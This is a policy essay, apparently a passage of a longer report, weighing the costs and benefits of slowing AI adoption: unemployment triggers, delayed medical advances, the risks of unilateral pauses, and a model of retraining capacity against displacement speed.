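Anthropic (2026) says in its economic policy framework that it would support rules and incentives to manage the pace of job displacement if unemployment reached around 10%. It wants these measures to apply to every firm, because one that slows down alone "simply cedes the market to those that do not".

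This is a notable offer from a company that sells the technology, but 10% unemployment is a late point at which to act. In the extreme scenario that Korinek and colleagues modelled, American unemployment is 11.9% at the start of 2030, after most of the sudden change has happened. If Congress started writing the rules at 10%, they might not take effect until 2031 or later. Unemployment might also never reach 10% if office workers kept their jobs by accepting much lower pay. Anthropic also suggests watching wages and the labour share. A law passed in advance, with automatic triggers based on several of these figures, would solve most of the problem.

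The economists' statement of July 2026 doesn't ask anyone to slow down, though it is sometimes grouped with these proposals. ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) reports that more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed it, including 16 Nobel laureates. In four sentences, they warn of a change larger than the Industrial Revolution in much less time. They say leaders must build institutions that steer AI towards complementing people, and Brookings would call most of this a steer.

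### What delay costs

The clearest harm from delaying AI is that medical advances could arrive later. Cancer kills about ten million people a year. If AI would eventually prevent half of those deaths, as some optimists hope, a one-year delay in reaching that point would mean about five million more deaths. Nobody knows whether AI will do this, but anyone who takes the economic dangers of powerful AI seriously should take this possibility seriously too.

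Delaying AI by a year wouldn't necessarily delay treatment by a year, though. As in the London X-ray trial, patients might still have to wait for the other steps. If drug trials and hospitals hold up a treatment, a slightly later model may delay it by only a few weeks. The delay would be longer for discoveries that depend mostly on thinking, such as finding a promising drug.

The economic cost of delay is easier to estimate. If everything in Korinek and colleagues' "substantial" scenario happened a year later, American output in early 2030 would be about 3% lower, or roughly $1 trillion a year. Poor countries would lose too, since they have the most to gain from cheap medical and legal advice.

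The benefits that a slowdown delays depend heavily on what a government slows. A tax on replacing claims handlers with AI postpones some savings for insurers but doesn't delay cancer research. A pause in training all advanced models delays both. People who want to protect workers therefore have a good reason to prefer narrow restrictions, while people who worry about new weapons or stolen models may need broad ones.

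### Who gains from a pause

A pause by careful developers also gives less careful ones time to catch up. If the leading companies alone paused for four months, they could lose their whole lead over open-weight models.

This could also hurt defenders. In the earlier example, hospitals needed nine months for repairs but were exposed for only five, because they got the closed model four months before criminals had an open-weight equivalent. If the closed developer alone delays its model by four months, the hospitals lose that head start and are exposed for all nine months. If everyone slows down by four months, the hospitals keep their head start and get four more months for general repairs, which could cut their exposure to one month if they use the time well.

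A pause can be useful if all AI companies join it but dangerous if only one does. The difference may be smaller in practice, because developers of open-weight models learn a lot from closed ones and might also slow down if the leading companies stopped.

Pauses can also concentrate power in ways that make a coup easier. A company that delays releasing a model may still use it internally, so during the delay its executives have far better AI than legislators, journalists or competitors. A licensing system for large training runs would favour companies that already have the staff to apply, and would give whoever issues the licences influence over every company that needs one.

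#### Restricting AI and spreading it

Barak's recommendations show how hard it is to avoid one danger without increasing the other. He wants models to refuse dangerous questions about biology, but he also wants the people who monitor the government to have strong AI. A restriction that prevents terrorists from using powerful models may also prevent a local newspaper from using them.

In biology, developers can mostly restrict dangerous capabilities while keeping useful ones available. A reporter checking a city's contracts for fraud needs a model that can read 10,000 documents, but doesn't need one that can explain how to grow a virus. Separating the two is harder in cyber security, where the skills used to find a flaw in a ministry's surveillance system can also be used to find one in a hospital's system. Checking users' identities helps, but someone then has to decide which journalists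 are legitimate, and that should not be a government that wants to avoid scrutiny.

The restrictions can also be temporary. Keeping a capability from the public for six months while hospitals make repairs is quite different from reserving it for the army indefinitely. An expiry date that officials would have to justify extending makes it harder to turn a short delay into indefinite military-only use.

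### Why adaptation needs a deadline

People who favour pacing can reply that adaptation often doesn't happen. Bernardi and colleagues point out that society took decades to act on smoking after the harm was widely understood. They also cite an OECD estimate that only 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation. Nobody makes much money from a disease-monitoring network that is never needed, and a minister who pays for one gets little credit if no epidemic comes.

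Some preparations also have to start long before anyone can see the need for them. Anthropic proposes giving Americans investment accounts that share in the growth AI brings. If such an account starts with $5,000 and earns 5% a year, it holds about $13,300 after twenty years but only $6,100 after four. If transformative AI arrived suddenly, accounts opened at the first sign of trouble would cover only a few months' rent. Anthropic says the accounts would be too slow to cushion job losses in the near term.

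It is less clear that a pause would make governments hurry. The approach of powerful AI already gives them a deadline, and postponing that deadline could make preparation look less urgent. During a two-year pause, governments might spend eighteen months on consultation and then rush the remaining work in the last six. The EU postponed a deadline in its AI Act when companies and regulators weren't ready for it.

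A government could instead tie the pace of AI to particular preparations. For instance, it could let AI take over benefit decisions once the appeals tribunal can hear cases within three months, and let developers publish a certain kind of model once the main hospital suppliers have installed their repairs. People who want to go faster would then have a reason to pay for the preparations, and AI companies might buy hospitals new computers.

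Opponents of AI would also have a reason to obstruct the preparation, since the limit would stay in place until the targets were met. A condition such as "when society is ready" would not work, because anyone could claim that society wasn't ready. The targets would have to be specific, and an outside body would have to check whether they had been met.

### When the two help each other

Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too Fast to Adjust*, models the race between adoption and retraining. AI spreads along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Displaced workers join a queue for retraining, and if the queue is too long, some give up on work for good. In a simple version of the model, the largest share of workers displaced in any one year is

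share of jobs eventually automated × *k* ÷ 4

where *k* measures how fast AI spreads.

Suppose AI eventually displaces 40% of workers. If *k* is 0.2, the displacement takes about 22 years to go from 10% to 90% complete, and it peaks at 2% of workers a year. If *k* is 1, it takes a little over four years and peaks at 10%. The same number of people lose their jobs either way. But if the country can retrain and place only 3% of its workers a year, it can keep up only in the slow case. In the fast case, many people have to wait for retraining and new jobs.

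Levy Yeyati concludes that the best speed of adoption is below the one the market would choose, because firms don't consider the queue they create. He also finds that better retraining raises the best speed, so a country that can retrain more workers has less need to slow adoption. The two policies are therefore partly substitutes, but they also work together, because slowing adoption gives a country time to build retraining capacity. If the country in the example slowed adoption enough to make it last about seven years, displacement would peak at 6% a year, and the country would have to double its retraining capacity instead of more than tripling it.

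He uses Henry Ford's moving assembly line of 1913–14 to illustrate the disruption rapid change can cause. Output per worker tripled within eighteen months, but annual staff turnover reached 370%, and Ford more than doubled wages because he still needed workers to stay. An insurer that no longer needs its clerks has no such reason to spend money on them, so a government would have to step in sooner.

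In the model, as in the other economic papers, retrained workers can find jobs, which is a weakness. If they can't, slowing AI down still gives the country time to set up income support, but more training won't get them back to work. Anthropic warns that some measures suited to a temporary shock could then do harm, by tying people's income to employment when society needs to make it less dependent on having a job. A subsidy for keeping staff, for example, is useful if the jobs will last, but otherwise it delays the change without preparing anybody for it.

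Outside the labour market, extra time helps most when a defence takes years to build and someone is already building it. A country with a half-finished disease-monitoring network can use a year's pause to complete most of the rest, but if a country hasn't found the money to start one, the pause mostly just delays the danger by a year.
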